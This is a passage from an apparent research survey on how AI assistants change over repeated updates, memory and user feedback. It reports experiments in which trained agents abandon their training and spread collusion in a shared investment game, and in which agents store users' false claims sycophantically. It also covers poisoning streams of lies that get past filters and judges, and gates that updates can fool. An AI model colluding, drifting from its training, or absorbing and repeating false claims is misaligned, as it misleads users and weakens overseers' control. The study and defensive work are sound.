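In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested the more specific hypothesis that if an agent repeatedly gains by departing from its training, its experience will eventually outweigh the training, and the departure will then reinforce itself.

In the first test, an agent solved maths problems either by writing Python code, which deducted 0.7 units from its score, or by reasoning alone, which deducted 0.2. A correct answer added 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. If the agent can solve an easy problem either way, it scores 1.0 by reasoning and 0.5 by writing code. On a hard problem, writing code gives a higher expected score if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

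Han and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to favour code. They trained one with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the other with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. They then tested both models on 157 hard problems after zero to five rounds of easy ones. During the easy rounds, each model saw its past choices and rewards.

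| Model | Measure on hard problems | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Used code | 58.6% | 47.8% | 45.2% | 45.9% | 49.7% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Correct | 32.5% | 26.8% | 19.7% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 25.5% |
| Qwen, untrained | Used code | 45.2% | 52.9% | 38.2% | 32.5% | 27.4% | 24.8% |
| Qwen, untrained | Correct | 54.8% | 52.9% | 52.2% | 47.8% | 52.2% | 50.3% |
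| Qwen, DPO | Used code | 59.2% | 58.6% | 45.2% | 36.9% | 37.6% | 28.7% |
| Qwen, DPO | Correct | 62.4% | 52.9% | 43.3% | 52.2% | 44.6% | 49.0% |
| Qwen, GRPO | Used code | 57.3% | 41.4% | 32.5% | 26.8% | 22.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, GRPO | Correct | 59.2% | 52.2% | 55.4% | 52.9% | 52.2% | 45.2% |

The trained habit clearly weakened. The GRPO version began by using code more than the untrained model and ended by using it less. Both trained versions also lost 13 to 14 points of accuracy, while the untrained model lost 4.5. Han and colleagues point out that the trained versions finished below the untrained one, but the gap was only eight questions for GRPO and two for DPO, which could be chance. Accuracy also fluctuated between rounds. Some of the decline may come from the growing length of the conversation, which the experiment can't rule out because it had no comparison group that solved the same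 easy problems without seeing rewards.

It is also debatable whether the agents broke a rule, because their instructions told them to choose whichever strategy maximised expected reward. An example prompt in the paper pairs a hard geometry problem with a reward of 1.2 for a correct answer. If agents saw that figure on the hard problems, using code would have increased expected reward only if it raised the chance of success by more than 42 percentage points, and giving it up would often have been the right choice.

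### How a habit spreads between agents

Han and colleagues then had eight copies of Qwen3-8B play a game for three rounds. Each agent decided whether to "collude", which benefited it only if enough others did the same. After each round, every agent saw the others' choices and the outcome. With a threshold of four, the untrained agents colluded in 76.8% of their choices, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO.

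That protection wore off over successive rounds. In one game among GRPO-trained agents, five of the eight colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Agents that had held back cited the earlier success as their reason for joining. The outcome depended heavily on how many agents were needed for collusion to succeed, and much less on the size of the possible gain. Collusion grew when two or four agents were enough, but when it took six or eight, early failures often drove it almost to zero.

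In the example prompts, the agents had to decide whether to invest $1 million in a shared pool, and their stated aim was to finish with as much capital as possible. The prompts didn't use the word "collude", forbid investing, or mention anyone who would lose by it. An agent that invests after seeing five investors succeed has learned something true about the game. The experiment is good evidence that a choice can spread through a shared record of results, but weaker evidence that agents would spread a choice they recognised as wrong.

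Trained behaviour held up better in a third test, where two groups bargained for six rounds over a number such as a city's night-time noise limit. Business owners were supposed to push it up and residents to push it down. Han and colleagues counted a violation whenever an agent proposed a value that did not move in its side's direction. This included proposing no change, which a negotiator might call a compromise. Violations rose in untrained Qwen and in GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed low throughout in the DPO version. Prior training broke down in the maths test and weakened in the investment game when success was easy, but it lasted through the bargaining.

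Released assistants seldom see a numerical reward after each answer, and few operators would tell them to maximise one. The incentives in these tests are therefore much stronger and clearer than those in ordinary use. Weaker incentives do occur in released assistants, as with the GPT-4o update that was trained partly on users' ratings. Memory can have a similar effect without training. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes persistent sycophancy, in which an agent saves a user's claim and treats it as trusted context in a later chat. If a postgraduate wrongly insists that she has five days to submit a certificate, the assistant could give her the same wrong deadline the next month without her insisting.

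### Companions and shared history

Some people talk to an AI companion about their lives every day, so its usefulness depends heavily on what it remembers. In July 2026, Venkit and colleagues published ANCHOR (unrelated to anchoring as a training method), which studied whether such companions stay consistent over time. According to *RealCompanion* (2026), ANCHOR covered 2,008 conversations, 27 personas and three memory settings. Accuracy on questions about the shared history averaged 44.4%, and recall of the user's state was close to chance under all three memory settings.

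These two measures can give different results, since a companion might follow the course of a relationship fairly well and still misjudge how the user is doing now. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that these agents are much worse at bringing up a stored fact unprompted than at finding it when a question calls for it. An ordinary recall test could therefore make a companion look more attentive than its users find it.

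### Old notes that outlast the facts

An assistant can also fail by staying the same when the world changes. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that had to choose the right tool for each task and could consult notes on what had worked before. Partway through, the correct choice reversed without warning. After that, an agent that only ever added notes succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, while an agent with no memory succeeded on 30.9%. The results were almost the same (20.3% against 29.8%) when the agents had to process real files.

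According to Zhou and colleagues, memory does more harm than good if ξη > b, where ξ is the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated note, η is the probability that it then follows the note, and b is the benefit it gets from notes that are still correct. For example, if an agent retrieves an outdated note on 60% of tasks and follows it half of those times, outdated notes cause errors on 30% of tasks. Correct notes would have to raise the success rate by more than 30 percentage points for memory to help overall.

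Replacing each old note with the latest one did not help in this simulation. The agent that did this saved only successful experiences, and its old method stopped producing them after the reversal, so it had no new note to replace the old one. Zhou and colleagues' system, TEPA, also counts failures. It files each note under a topic and stops using the note when its record becomes too poor, but keeps a copy for later inspection. TEPA raised success after the reversal to 95.0%.

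The withdrawal rule has to give weight to recent results. TEPA estimates a note's reliability as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), where s and f are the number of times evidence has supported and contradicted the note, respectively. A note with ten successes would need 25 contradictions before this estimate dropped below the threshold of 0.3. TEPA therefore also withdraws a note if its recent success rate falls below 0.34, once the note has at least three results.

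Zhou and colleagues found a larger gap when a user's preferences reversed. The agent that only added notes scored 13.8%, against 83.7% for an agent with no memory. A version of TEPA that tests new notes before using them avoided this harm and scored 91.0% over the whole run, but its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of the agent with no memory.

Correcting a note may not be enough if the agent has already drawn conclusions from it. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested this with 462 questions asked after a correction. Accuracy was 90.7% when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory and 99.6% when the researchers removed it. Replacing it with an unrelated conclusion of the same form and length gave 99.1%, so the harm came from the conclusion's content rather than the space it took up. At the university, staff might correct the undergraduate deadline to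 five days but miss a second note, based on the old deadline, that records a particular student's certificate as late.

Agents also lose the conditions attached to what they store. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the memories of two agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the stored suggestions that the other party had never acknowledged, 86 to 100% appeared as confirmed facts. Hermes still held the old value after 27 to 47% of revisions. When a stored suggestion had limits on where it applied, OpenJarvis kept them in only 4 to 11% of cases, so a rule for undergraduates could be stored as a rule for everyone.

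*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) recommends overwriting old notes about facts that change, such as addresses and schedules. Agents that instead searched a growing store found old and new values side by side, with nothing to show which was current. They sometimes averaged the two, sometimes asked the user, and sometimes picked the old one. But overwriting can destroy useful lessons. In *AMBER* (2026), which studied agents that browse the web, agents that kept rewriting their memories usually lost an error message within two steps. They then repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for agents that only added notes. An operator might therefore overwrite deadlines but keep a running list of past mistakes.

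*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) found that a gate relying on the majority of stored notes lets in false notes and rejects corrections once most of the store is false.

People often don't announce that a preference has changed. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 models on 4,245 questions about users' preferences, some of which had changed over a long history. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When the models answered wrongly, they picked the outdated preference 29.2% of the time, against the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong options. On a set of 981 rewritten questions, the gap was 1.8 points when the change was stated in the history and 3.6 when it was only implied. These effects are consistent but small. Ten of the models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, so most of their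 errors had other causes.

Agents can be designed to revise what they remember. *PreCoMem* (2026) describes a memory that gives less weight to notes as confidence in them falls. In simulated conversations with five invented users, its accuracy fell only from 84.3% to 82.0% over 1,050 turns and three changes of preference.

### Simulated users and short tests

In a simulation, researchers know exactly when a fact changed and what the right answer is afterwards, which they rarely know in real conversations. They can also rerun the same history with one note removed, as *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* did to trace errors to a single conclusion. A simulated failure is good evidence that a mechanism can cause that failure, but the failure rate depends on choices the researchers made. In Zhou and colleagues' tool and preference tests, the agents were fixed programs, not language models,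 so the 21.0% score reflects a way of storing notes more than an assistant's behaviour. On a separate test where a language model answered the questions, adding notes without withdrawing any scored 58.3%, while TEPA and simple replacement both scored 89.0%. TEPA's score fell to 4.0% when questions required the model to connect several facts.

The length of a test matters most for rare events. Shao and colleagues' refund agent would have passed a test that stopped at round 50. If one conversation in 1,000 taught an agent a harmful lesson, a test of 100 conversations would include one less than 10% of the time, but an assistant that handles thousands of conversations a day would meet several daily. Three rounds of an investment game, or five easy maths problems, can show how quickly an agent responds to a strong incentive, but they are too short to show much about whether a weak incentive would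 have the same effect over a year.

Studies with real people are starting to fill this gap, but they are still small. *RealCompanion* contains every message that ten people sent to an AI companion over several months. In *MemUse* (2026), forty people kept a diary with an AI companion called Luke between November 2025 and February 2026, writing about whatever they liked. Each session used one of seven memory settings, chosen at random. This allows a fair comparison of people's satisfaction with individual sessions, but it cannot show what one setting does over months, because nobody stayed on the same setting. To measure slow drift, researchers would have to keep each person on one setting and ask the companion the same test questions every month.

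## What can be proved about a sequence of updates

Experiments measure what particular updates did to particular models. An operator who plans to update an assistant every month would like a guarantee that also covers future updates. Some such guarantees can be proved, mostly with short counting and probability arguments, but each rests on assumptions that the operator can check only in part.

### Separating intended change from leakage

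When the university compares its incumbent with a candidate, the share of all questions on which the two decide differently is

φ = m·λ_in + (1 − m)·λ.

Here m is the share of questions inside the declared scope, λ_in is the share of those questions on which the decision changes, and λ is the leakage, the share of questions outside the scope on which the decision changes. Suppose undergraduates' questions about certificates for missed exams make up 4% of what the assistant receives. The update changes the decision on 60% of them, and the rest concern matters it doesn't affect, such as what a certificate must contain. With no leakage, φ is 0.04 × 0.6 = 2.4%. With leakage of 2%, it is about 4.3%.

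A limit of 2% on total change would therefore reject a perfect update. In Usama and Qadir's test, news questions made up 8.9% of the pool and the new filing rule changed 23.7% of Qwen's decisions on them, so total change would have been at least 2.1% even if nothing had leaked. If the university raised the limit to 5%, a failed update that taught undergraduates nothing could change 5.2% of the answers outside the scope and still pass. A limit on λ alone avoids both problems because it does not depend on how much the update was meant to change.

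Staff have to fix the scope before training, or they could define it to include whatever changed. If they found that the candidate's answers about coursework deadlines had changed and then added coursework to the scope, leakage would fall with no change to the model. Leakage would be zero if every question were in scope, so a leakage figure is informative only alongside m.

A scope written in words also needs a program to decide which questions belong to it, and that program will make mistakes. If it classifies some postgraduates' questions as undergraduates', changes to those answers are not counted. Usama and Qadir show that the true leaked share of all questions is at most the measured share plus the share the program wrongly included. If the program wrongly includes 0.5% of all questions, the university has to add 0.5 percentage points to its bound.

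Total change is still useful for checking whether the candidate is less accurate, which is the aim of *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026). When two models give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so only their disagreements can affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on 3% of questions, accuracy has fallen by at most three points, and staff can establish this without knowing any correct answers. To rule out a smaller loss, they have to look up correct answers, but only for questions on which the models disagree. The number of answers they need grows roughly as φ²/ε², where φ is the disagreement rate and ε is the largest loss they will tolerate. With a random sample of all questions, it would grow as φ/ε². When φ is 3%, comparing the models first therefore reduces the number of answers needed by a factor of about 33, and Balachandran proves that no method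 can do much better.

Because corrections and new errors can cancel out, an operator still needs a separate limit on leakage.

### How far probabilities must move before an answer changes

A simple inequality connects leakage, which is a count of decisions, to the changes in probability that training produces. Suppose the incumbent, asked whether late coursework needs a doctor's certificate, gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. The gap g between its top two options is 0.2. For the candidate to answer "no", the fall in the probability of "yes" plus the rise in the probability of "no" must be at least g.

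In general, let p₀ stand for the incumbent's probabilities and p₁ for the candidate's. Let i be the option the incumbent chooses and j the different option the candidate chooses. The incumbent's gap gives p₀(i) − p₀(j) ≥ g, and the candidate's choice gives p₁(j) ≥ p₁(i). Adding these and rearranging,

[p₀(i) − p₁(i)] + [p₁(j) − p₀(j)] ≥ g.

The total variation distance, TV, is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all options, so it must be at least g/2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that KL ≥ 2·TV². Putting the two together,

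KL ≥ 2·(g/2)² = g²/2.

This is the flip condition. With a gap of 0.2, the answer cannot change unless the KL divergence from incumbent to candidate reaches 0.02 nats. The bound is almost exact here, because moving both probabilities to 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.0201 nats.

The condition also explains why a large shift can leave a confident answer unchanged. When "yes" starts at 0.9 and "no" at 0.1, the gap is 0.8 and a flip requires a divergence of at least 0.32 nats. A candidate that lowers "yes" to 0.6 has a divergence of only 0.226 nats, so its answer must still be "yes". However, a divergence above the minimum does not guarantee a flip. If "yes" rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the divergence is 0.311 nats, far above the 0.02 that a flip requires, and the answer is still "yes".

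A developer can apply the condition to each question outside the scope and count how many have a divergence of at least g²/2. This count is an upper bound on leakage for those questions. Across the 256 trained variants that Usama and Qadir examined, leakage was typically about half the bound and never less than about a fifth of it. Developers can compute the count without knowing the correct answers, so it can serve as a low-effort screen before a formal audit. Of 99 variants whose bound was below 10% on questions the developer already had, 93 leaked less than 5% on the separate audit questions.

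The developer loses most of this precision by averaging the divergence first. For any γ, leakage is at most the share of questions on which the incumbent's top two options are within γ of each other, plus 2K/γ², where K is the average divergence outside the scope. If K is 0.01 nats and γ is 0.5, the second term alone is 8%. For 53 of the 256 variants, the averaged bound was 100% or more, so it placed no limit on leakage.

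### A certificate that stays valid however often staff look

The university can measure leakage directly by sending the same incoming questions to both models, showing students only the incumbent's replies, and recording whether the decisions differ. It doesn't need to know the correct answers. Suppose it will accept at most 2% leakage (ε) and a 5% chance of error (δ). If an update leaks more than 2%, a valid procedure will certify it at most 5% of the time.

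The simplest procedure is to draw 149 questions from outside the scope and pass the candidate if none of the decisions changed. If leakage were 2%, the chance of seeing no change would be 0.98^149, or 4.9%. But this figure holds only if staff choose the number of questions beforehand and check the results once. In practice, people watch the results come in, and if a decision changes at question 80, they carry on and test again later. Each further check gives a bad update another chance to pass by chance.

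Usama and Qadir simulated 2,000 audits of updates that leaked exactly 2%. Staff who recalculated an ordinary confidence bound after every five questions, up to 20,000, would have wrongly passed the update in 33% of the audits. Staff who calculated the same bound only once, at the end, would have done so in 4.4%.

The remedy treats the audit as a series of bets. Staff start with an imaginary £1 and bet against the claim that leakage is at least 2%, at odds that would be fair if it were exactly 2%. If the claim is true, no betting strategy can make their money grow on average. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, then limits the chance that they *ever* reach £20 to one in 20. They can therefore check their total after every question and certify the update as soon as it reaches £20.

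Each bet depends on a guess q at the true leakage, below 2%. An unchanged decision multiplies the money by (1 − q)/(1 − ε), and a changed one multiplies it by q/ε. Guessing q = 0 earns the most while no decisions change, about 2% a question, but loses everything at the first change. Usama and Qadir's one-sided test therefore puts 50p on zero and splits the other 50p equally among nine guesses from 0.2% to 1.8%. If no decision changes, the total passes £20 at question 172.

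The other method spreads its bets over every possible leakage rate. It needs 451 unchanged decisions, but it gives an upper limit on leakage at every point in the audit, so staff need not settle on 2% in advance. In the simulation, it wrongly passed 0.05% of the borderline updates, compared with 3.3% for the one-sided test. No valid procedure can certify a leak-free update with fewer than about 149 questions on average.

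| True leakage | Median questions to certify below 2%, one-sided test | Median questions, method that needs no preset limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 175 | 455 |
| 0.5% | 385 | 910 |
| 1% | 1,070 | 2,340 |
| 1.5% | 5,310 | 10,350 |

(The simulation checked only every fifth question, so the figures for 0% are slightly above 172 and 451.)

For an assistant that answers 100,000 questions a day, even the last row of the table requires only a few hours' traffic. But re-batching alone changed 0.4 to 1.2% of multiple-choice decisions in Usama and Qadir's six models, so an operator cannot certify leakage much below 1% unless its servers give identical results under any batching. If staff audit four candidates and promote the best, they also have to divide the 5% among the four.

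A low average can hide serious damage to a small group. Suppose postgraduates' questions about certificates make up 1% of the traffic outside the scope. An update that gave every postgraduate the wrong deadline would leak only 1% and could still be certified. When Usama and Qadir trained Qwen on false facts with anchoring, overall leakage was 5.3%, but about nine in ten decisions on closely related questions changed. The university should therefore audit postgraduates' questions separately and reserve a share of the 5% for that audit. At 1% of traffic, collecting 451 of these questions would take about half a day.

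### What fifty updates can add up to

Suppose the university installs a series of updates, each with its own scope and its own certificate. If the original assistant and the latest one decide differently on some question, then at least one update along the way must have changed that decision. If the question lies outside every declared scope, that change was leakage. The share of questions that are outside all the scopes and have a different decision from the original is therefore at most

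ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T,

where T is the number of updates and ℓ_t is the share of all questions that update number t changed outside its own scope. For one update, ℓ equals (1 − m)·λ, which is never more than λ.

If each update is certified to change the answers to at most 2% of questions, the limit is 10% after five updates and 100% after fifty, which guarantees nothing. Fifty updates would reach that limit only if each changed the answers to different questions and none changed an answer back. If each update instead changed the answers to a random 2% of questions, about 64% would have changed at least once after fifty. The real figure may be lower still, since updates tend to change the same close decisions, but the certificates alone cannot prove that.

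The guarantee also covers less traffic as updates accumulate, because the bound applies only to questions that no update was meant to affect. Ten updates with non-overlapping scopes of 4% each would leave 40% of the university's traffic outside the guarantee.

Comparing the latest version directly with the original gives a much tighter limit than adding up the limits for each update, as in the FDA's patient-monitor example. Usama and Qadir applied four anchored updates in a row to each of two models, Qwen and Llama. The original and final versions differed on 4.3% of decisions outside all four scopes for Qwen and 5.8% for Llama. Adding up the certificates for the separate steps gave limits of 12.0% and 17.6%, while a direct audit of the final version against the original gave 5.2% and 6.8%. The university would have to keep the original model and run it on current questions, which takes computing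 time but no extra work from the examinations office.

Errors in the certificates also accumulate, but an operator can control these. If each of fifty bad updates had an independent 5% chance of wrongly earning a certificate, the chance that at least one did so would be 92%. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit the total error by giving test number k an error allowance of δ/[k(k + 1)]. With δ at 5%, the allowances are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, and their sum never exceeds 5%, however many tests there are. The extra testing this requires is modest. With the one-sided test, a leak-free update would need about 210 questions on the first test and about 570 on the fiftieth.

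Wu and colleagues use this allowance for a gate that accepts only updates shown to improve a chosen score. With 95% probability, every accepted update raises the true average of that score, provided the score and the traffic stay the same. Balachandran's result for a sequence of updates is similar, except that a "no regression" verdict allows a small loss. These losses can add up over many updates even if every verdict is correct, and the error allowance does not limit them.

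Statisticians call this slow decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials that test only whether a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found that it happened often in simulations that used simple policies to approve a series of updates.

Requiring every update to strictly improve the score does not solve the problem if the score leaves something out. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* with a small construction. A program solves 20 tasks correctly but takes longer on each than the test allows, so its tested score is zero. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another that the test was already marking as a failure. Every update therefore passes an accurate gate without anyone trying to cheat it. After ten updates,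 the tested score has risen from 0 to 10, but the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 20 to 10.

The university could have a similar problem if its regression suite scored only the assistant's first reply, and updates gradually improved first replies while making follow-up answers worse. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger budget, which would reveal the loss in their example. Nobody yet knows how quickly such losses could grow if the process that proposes updates adapts to the schedule of larger tests.

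### Why each audit needs new questions

The certificates assume that the audit questions had no influence on the models being compared. This assumption is easy to violate by accident. Suppose the university keeps one file of 2,000 questions, trains four candidates each month and promotes whichever changes the fewest answers on the file. Even though it never trains on the questions, after a year it has repeatedly selected models for doing well on them, so results on the file will tend to understate leakage on other questions.

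Fresh traffic avoids this, and a busy assistant receives plenty of it for common questions. Rare questions take longer to collect. For example, if only three postgraduates a week ask about late certificates, gathering even 172 of their questions would take more than a year.

Staff could keep using the old file with a much stricter test that accounts for every route they might have taken to the present model. With four candidates at each step, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible routes by the fifth update, so Usama and Qadir would divide that update's error allowance by 1,024. If staff can also reject all four candidates and keep the incumbent, there are five choices each time and 3,125 routes. The required sample grows with each update, but much more slowly than the number of routes, because it depends on the logarithm of that number.

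### When a gate does more good than harm

A gate that makes mistakes may still be worth having. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, work out when, using five quantities:

- π, the share of proposed changes that would help
- G, the average gain from a helpful change
- L, the average loss from a harmful one
- α, the share of helpful changes that the gate accepts
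- β, the share of harmful changes that it accepts

A proposal is helpful and accepted with probability πα, and harmful and accepted with probability (1 − π)β. The average effect per proposal is therefore παG − (1 − π)βL, and the gate leaves the assistant better off on average only if

π·α·G > (1 − π)·β·L.

Suppose the assistant proposes 100 new notes about university rules, of which 30 would help (π = 0.3). A helpful note corrects two answers a week (G = 2) and a harmful one spoils three (L = 3). The gate accepts 80% of the helpful notes (α = 0.8), or 24, which correct 48 answers a week. If it also accepts 20% of the harmful notes (β = 0.20), 14 get through and spoil 42 answers, for a net gain of six correct answers a week. At β = 0.25, an average of 17.5 harmful notes get through and spoil 52.5 answers, for a net loss of 4.5. The break-even point is β = 0.48/2.1, or about 0.229.

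A stricter gate usually rejects more helpful changes too. If tightening it lowered α to 0.5 and β to 0.10, the gain would be 30 − 21 = 9 answers a week, up from six. If tightening lowered them to 0.2 and 0.05, the gain would be only 1.5. Rejecting every change gives a gain of zero and leaves all the old mistakes in place. The best setting depends heavily on π. If 60 of the 100 notes were helpful, the original gate could let through up to 80% of the harmful ones and still break even.

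Operators often try to lower β by requiring a change to pass several tests. If two tests each accept 40% of harmful notes and their mistakes are independent, both accept only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, which is below the break-even point. If both tests accept the same harmful notes, β stays at 40%. Two of NELL's components made the same mistake in this way about the cookies.

Most pairs of tests fall somewhere in between. For two tests that each accept 40% of harmful notes, the share that both accept is 0.16 + 0.24r, where r is the correlation between their mistakes. The pair stays below the break-even point only if r is less than about 0.29. (This assumes α is still 0.8 with both tests in place. If each accepted 80% of the helpful notes independently, both would accept only 64%.)

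In a trial on computer code, Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.164 between the mistakes of the tests an agent could see and the mistakes of a stronger set it could not see. Adding the visible tests to the stronger ones still changed none of the 479 decisions, because every bad change that passed the stronger tests also passed the visible ones. A low correlation therefore does not guarantee that an extra test will help.

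G and L also have to include every conversation a change will reach. A note that helps undergraduates but misleads postgraduates may look useful in a test that covers only undergraduates.

No automatic gate can judge every possible update correctly (α = 1 and β = 0). Moser and colleagues prove this with a candidate program that contains a copy of the gate. The program runs that copy on itself, then fails if the gate accepts it and works if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. Adding randomness or keeping the gate secret does not remove the limit, although secrecy makes such a program harder to construct.

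The proof works only if programs can run indefinitely. If the operator limits both running time and the number of proposals, exhaustive testing can produce a gate that is always right about the tested score, but it would still miss whatever that score leaves out. The theorem does not apply to gates that consult a person, but this does not mean that a person would decide better.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers gates that accept or reject updates using a score that overlaps for safe and unsafe updates. Under a broad class of schedules, a gate that becomes stricter fast enough to keep its total risk finite will accept only a limited number of good updates, however long it runs.

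### Testing the incumbent is not enough

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that tests of a model's inputs and outputs cannot guarantee how the model will behave after an update, even a harmless one. A developer's safety report on the incumbent therefore cannot replace testing the candidate. The leakage audit tests the candidate on the same questions as the incumbent, so this result does not invalidate the certificate. But a certificate for this month's update does not guarantee how the model will behave after next month's.

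### Stable traffic, comparable decisions and no verdict on quality

All the certificates depend on the audit questions resembling the ones students will ask later, which they may not in exam season. If no kind of question outside the scope becomes more than three times as common, the leaked share of all questions can at most triple, so a limit of 2% becomes 6%. This bound is useful only if staff can predict how the mix of questions will change.

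Balachandran simulated shifting traffic to see how often the certified range failed to contain the true difference between two models. The range was meant to fail at most 5% of the time, but it failed 6.4% of the time under gradual change and 15.9% under sudden bursts. Restarting the calculation on recent traffic almost eliminated the failures under gradual change, but the range still failed 6.5% of the time under sudden bursts.

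The decisions also have to be comparable. A program can easily check whether two models chose the same option or gave the same number of days, but it cannot reliably compare long conversations, where re-batching alone can change the substance of a reply. The university could extract and certify a few decisions from each reply, such as the deadline it gives and whether it refuses a request, but the tone and the rest of the advice would remain uncertified.

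Finally, a leakage certificate does not show whether the intended change is correct. If staff had mistyped the new rule and taught the assistant that undergraduates have six working days, the update could stay within its scope and still receive the certificate. Somebody still has to compare the new answers with the regulations.

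## Tests of filters on incoming claims

Staff can check one new deadline against the regulations, but they cannot check every claim by hand if an assistant learns from thousands of users. An operator would therefore like a program to screen each claim before the model learns it.

Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, tested five filters on a stream of true and false claims. Each filter answers a different question:

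- surprise: is the claim new to the model?
- the original model's prior (the answers it gave before any user taught it anything): does the claim contradict them?
- a verifier: does a judge, usually another language model, approve the claim?
- a regression suite: did learning the claim damage unrelated knowledge?
- a trusted source: does the evidence agree?

### A stream of facts and lies

Metales and Grabenheinrich invented 120 people and gave each a birthplace, profession, language, instrument and sport. They put 400 of these 600 facts into the stream as true claims that no model could already know, and turned the other 200 into lies by replacing the correct value with a wrong one. For lies about known facts, they used CounterFact, a dataset that pairs real facts with false versions, and included only facts that the model already got right.

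At the poison rate used in most runs, the stream contained 171 lies, split about equally between the two kinds, alongside the 400 true facts. Some runs added 100 legitimate corrections. These were also false versions from CounterFact, but the experiment treated them as recent changes in the world, such as a new office holder. A correction therefore looked the same to the model as a lie about a known fact.

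The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters and a Llama-3.2 model with 3 billion. Each learned through a LoRA adapter. Claims arrived in chunks of 16, and the filters chose which to accept. The program then trained a candidate adapter on the accepted claims, mixed with 32 accepted earlier, and used anchoring to preserve other known facts. It then either kept the new adapter or restored the previous one.

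Suppose two people tell the university's assistant how long undergraduates have to submit a certificate for a missed exam. One correctly says that the limit is now five working days, and the other says ten. The university trained the assistant on the old regulations before release, so the assistant gives "three" a probability of 0.95, "five" 0.001 and "ten" 0.0005.

### Surprise selects lies along with news

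Surprise is the average of −ln p over the words or word pieces in a claim, where p is the probability the model gives each one. Metales and Grabenheinrich's filter accepted a claim if its surprise was above 1 nat, meaning a typical probability below about 0.37. "Five" has a surprise of 6.9 nats and "ten" has 7.6, so both pass.

The idea comes from work on forgetting. In *SuRe*, Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) used surprise to choose which old training examples a model should rehearse while it learns new tasks. Their examples came from ordinary datasets, and they did not propose surprise as a test of truth.

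Surprise is a good signal of novelty. In *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026), a detector based on surprise distinguished new concepts from ones a system had been taught, with an AUC of 0.966. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen new concept scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

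But a lie about a known fact is nearly always surprising, because a model that gives the true answer a high probability must give the false one a low probability. With surprise as the only filter, the smallest Qwen model absorbed 99–100% of the lies about known facts and 68–86% of those about invented people, depending on the share of lies in the stream. A lie counted as absorbed if the model preferred it to the true answer or, for an invented person, to every other possible value. The other two models also absorbed essentially all the lies about known facts.

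Choosing training claims at random was slightly safer than choosing them by surprise alone. When Metales and Grabenheinrich compared the two methods, about a quarter of the training claims were lies either way, but the model absorbed 88.9% of the lies about known facts with random choice and 99.5% with surprise. The surprise-only version also stated 98% of these lies when it answered freely, though it repeated them much less often when the question was worded differently.

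### The original model's prior detects contradiction

The prior filter uses the original model to generate its own answer, then subtracts that answer's surprise from the claim's. It holds the claim back if the gap is at least 6 nats. A gap of 6 nats typically means that the claim is about 400 times less probable than the model's own answer. The gap is 6.9 nats for "five" and 7.5 for "ten", so the filter holds back both the correct deadline and the invented one.

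Across the three models, the gap separated lies about known facts from true new facts with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.83, meaning that a randomly chosen lie had a larger gap than a randomly chosen new fact about four times in five. The share of claims the filter classifies correctly is a separate measure that depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 6 nats, the filter held back 71–81% of these lies and 27–33% of the new facts.

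The share of true claims held back matters more when lies are rare. With the smallest model, the filter held back 76% of lies about known facts and 27% of true, new claims. If one claim in 100 were such a lie and the rest were true and new, it would hold back about 35 true claims for every lie it caught.

The filter separated lies from legitimate corrections little better than guessing (AUC 0.53). In those runs it held back 77% of the lies and 75% of the corrections. It also failed to recognise lies about invented people (AUC 0.49 to 0.50), since the model had no earlier answer for them to contradict.

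Metales and Grabenheinrich found that a simpler signal, the original model's confidence in its own answer, worked about as well without considering the claim at all. It separated lies about known facts from new facts with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.88. The prior filter therefore mostly detects that a claim concerns something the model already knows. If the original model learned something false, the filter will reject corrections to it.

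The filter can still save work. When it screened claims before a judge saw them, the judge had 43% fewer to assess. Without a judge, the filter cut the share of lies about known facts that the smallest model absorbed to 24%. But even after a check against sources, about 180 claims per run remained on hold, and Metales and Grabenheinrich did not measure how much work reviewing them would take. The filter adds no protection against an attacker who can run the original model, because the attacker can select lies that pass.

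### Judges that reject true corrections

When Metales and Grabenheinrich used a simulated judge with a fixed error rate, the model learned nearly every lie the judge approved and very few of those it rejected.

Real judges made a different kind of mistake. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash approved only about 2 of 170 lies in each run, but it rejected about half of the true claims, almost exactly the ones that came without a source. Two smaller judges, Llama 3.2 and Microsoft's phi4, then assessed a stream that included corrections.

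| Type of claim | Accepted by phi4 | Accepted by Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
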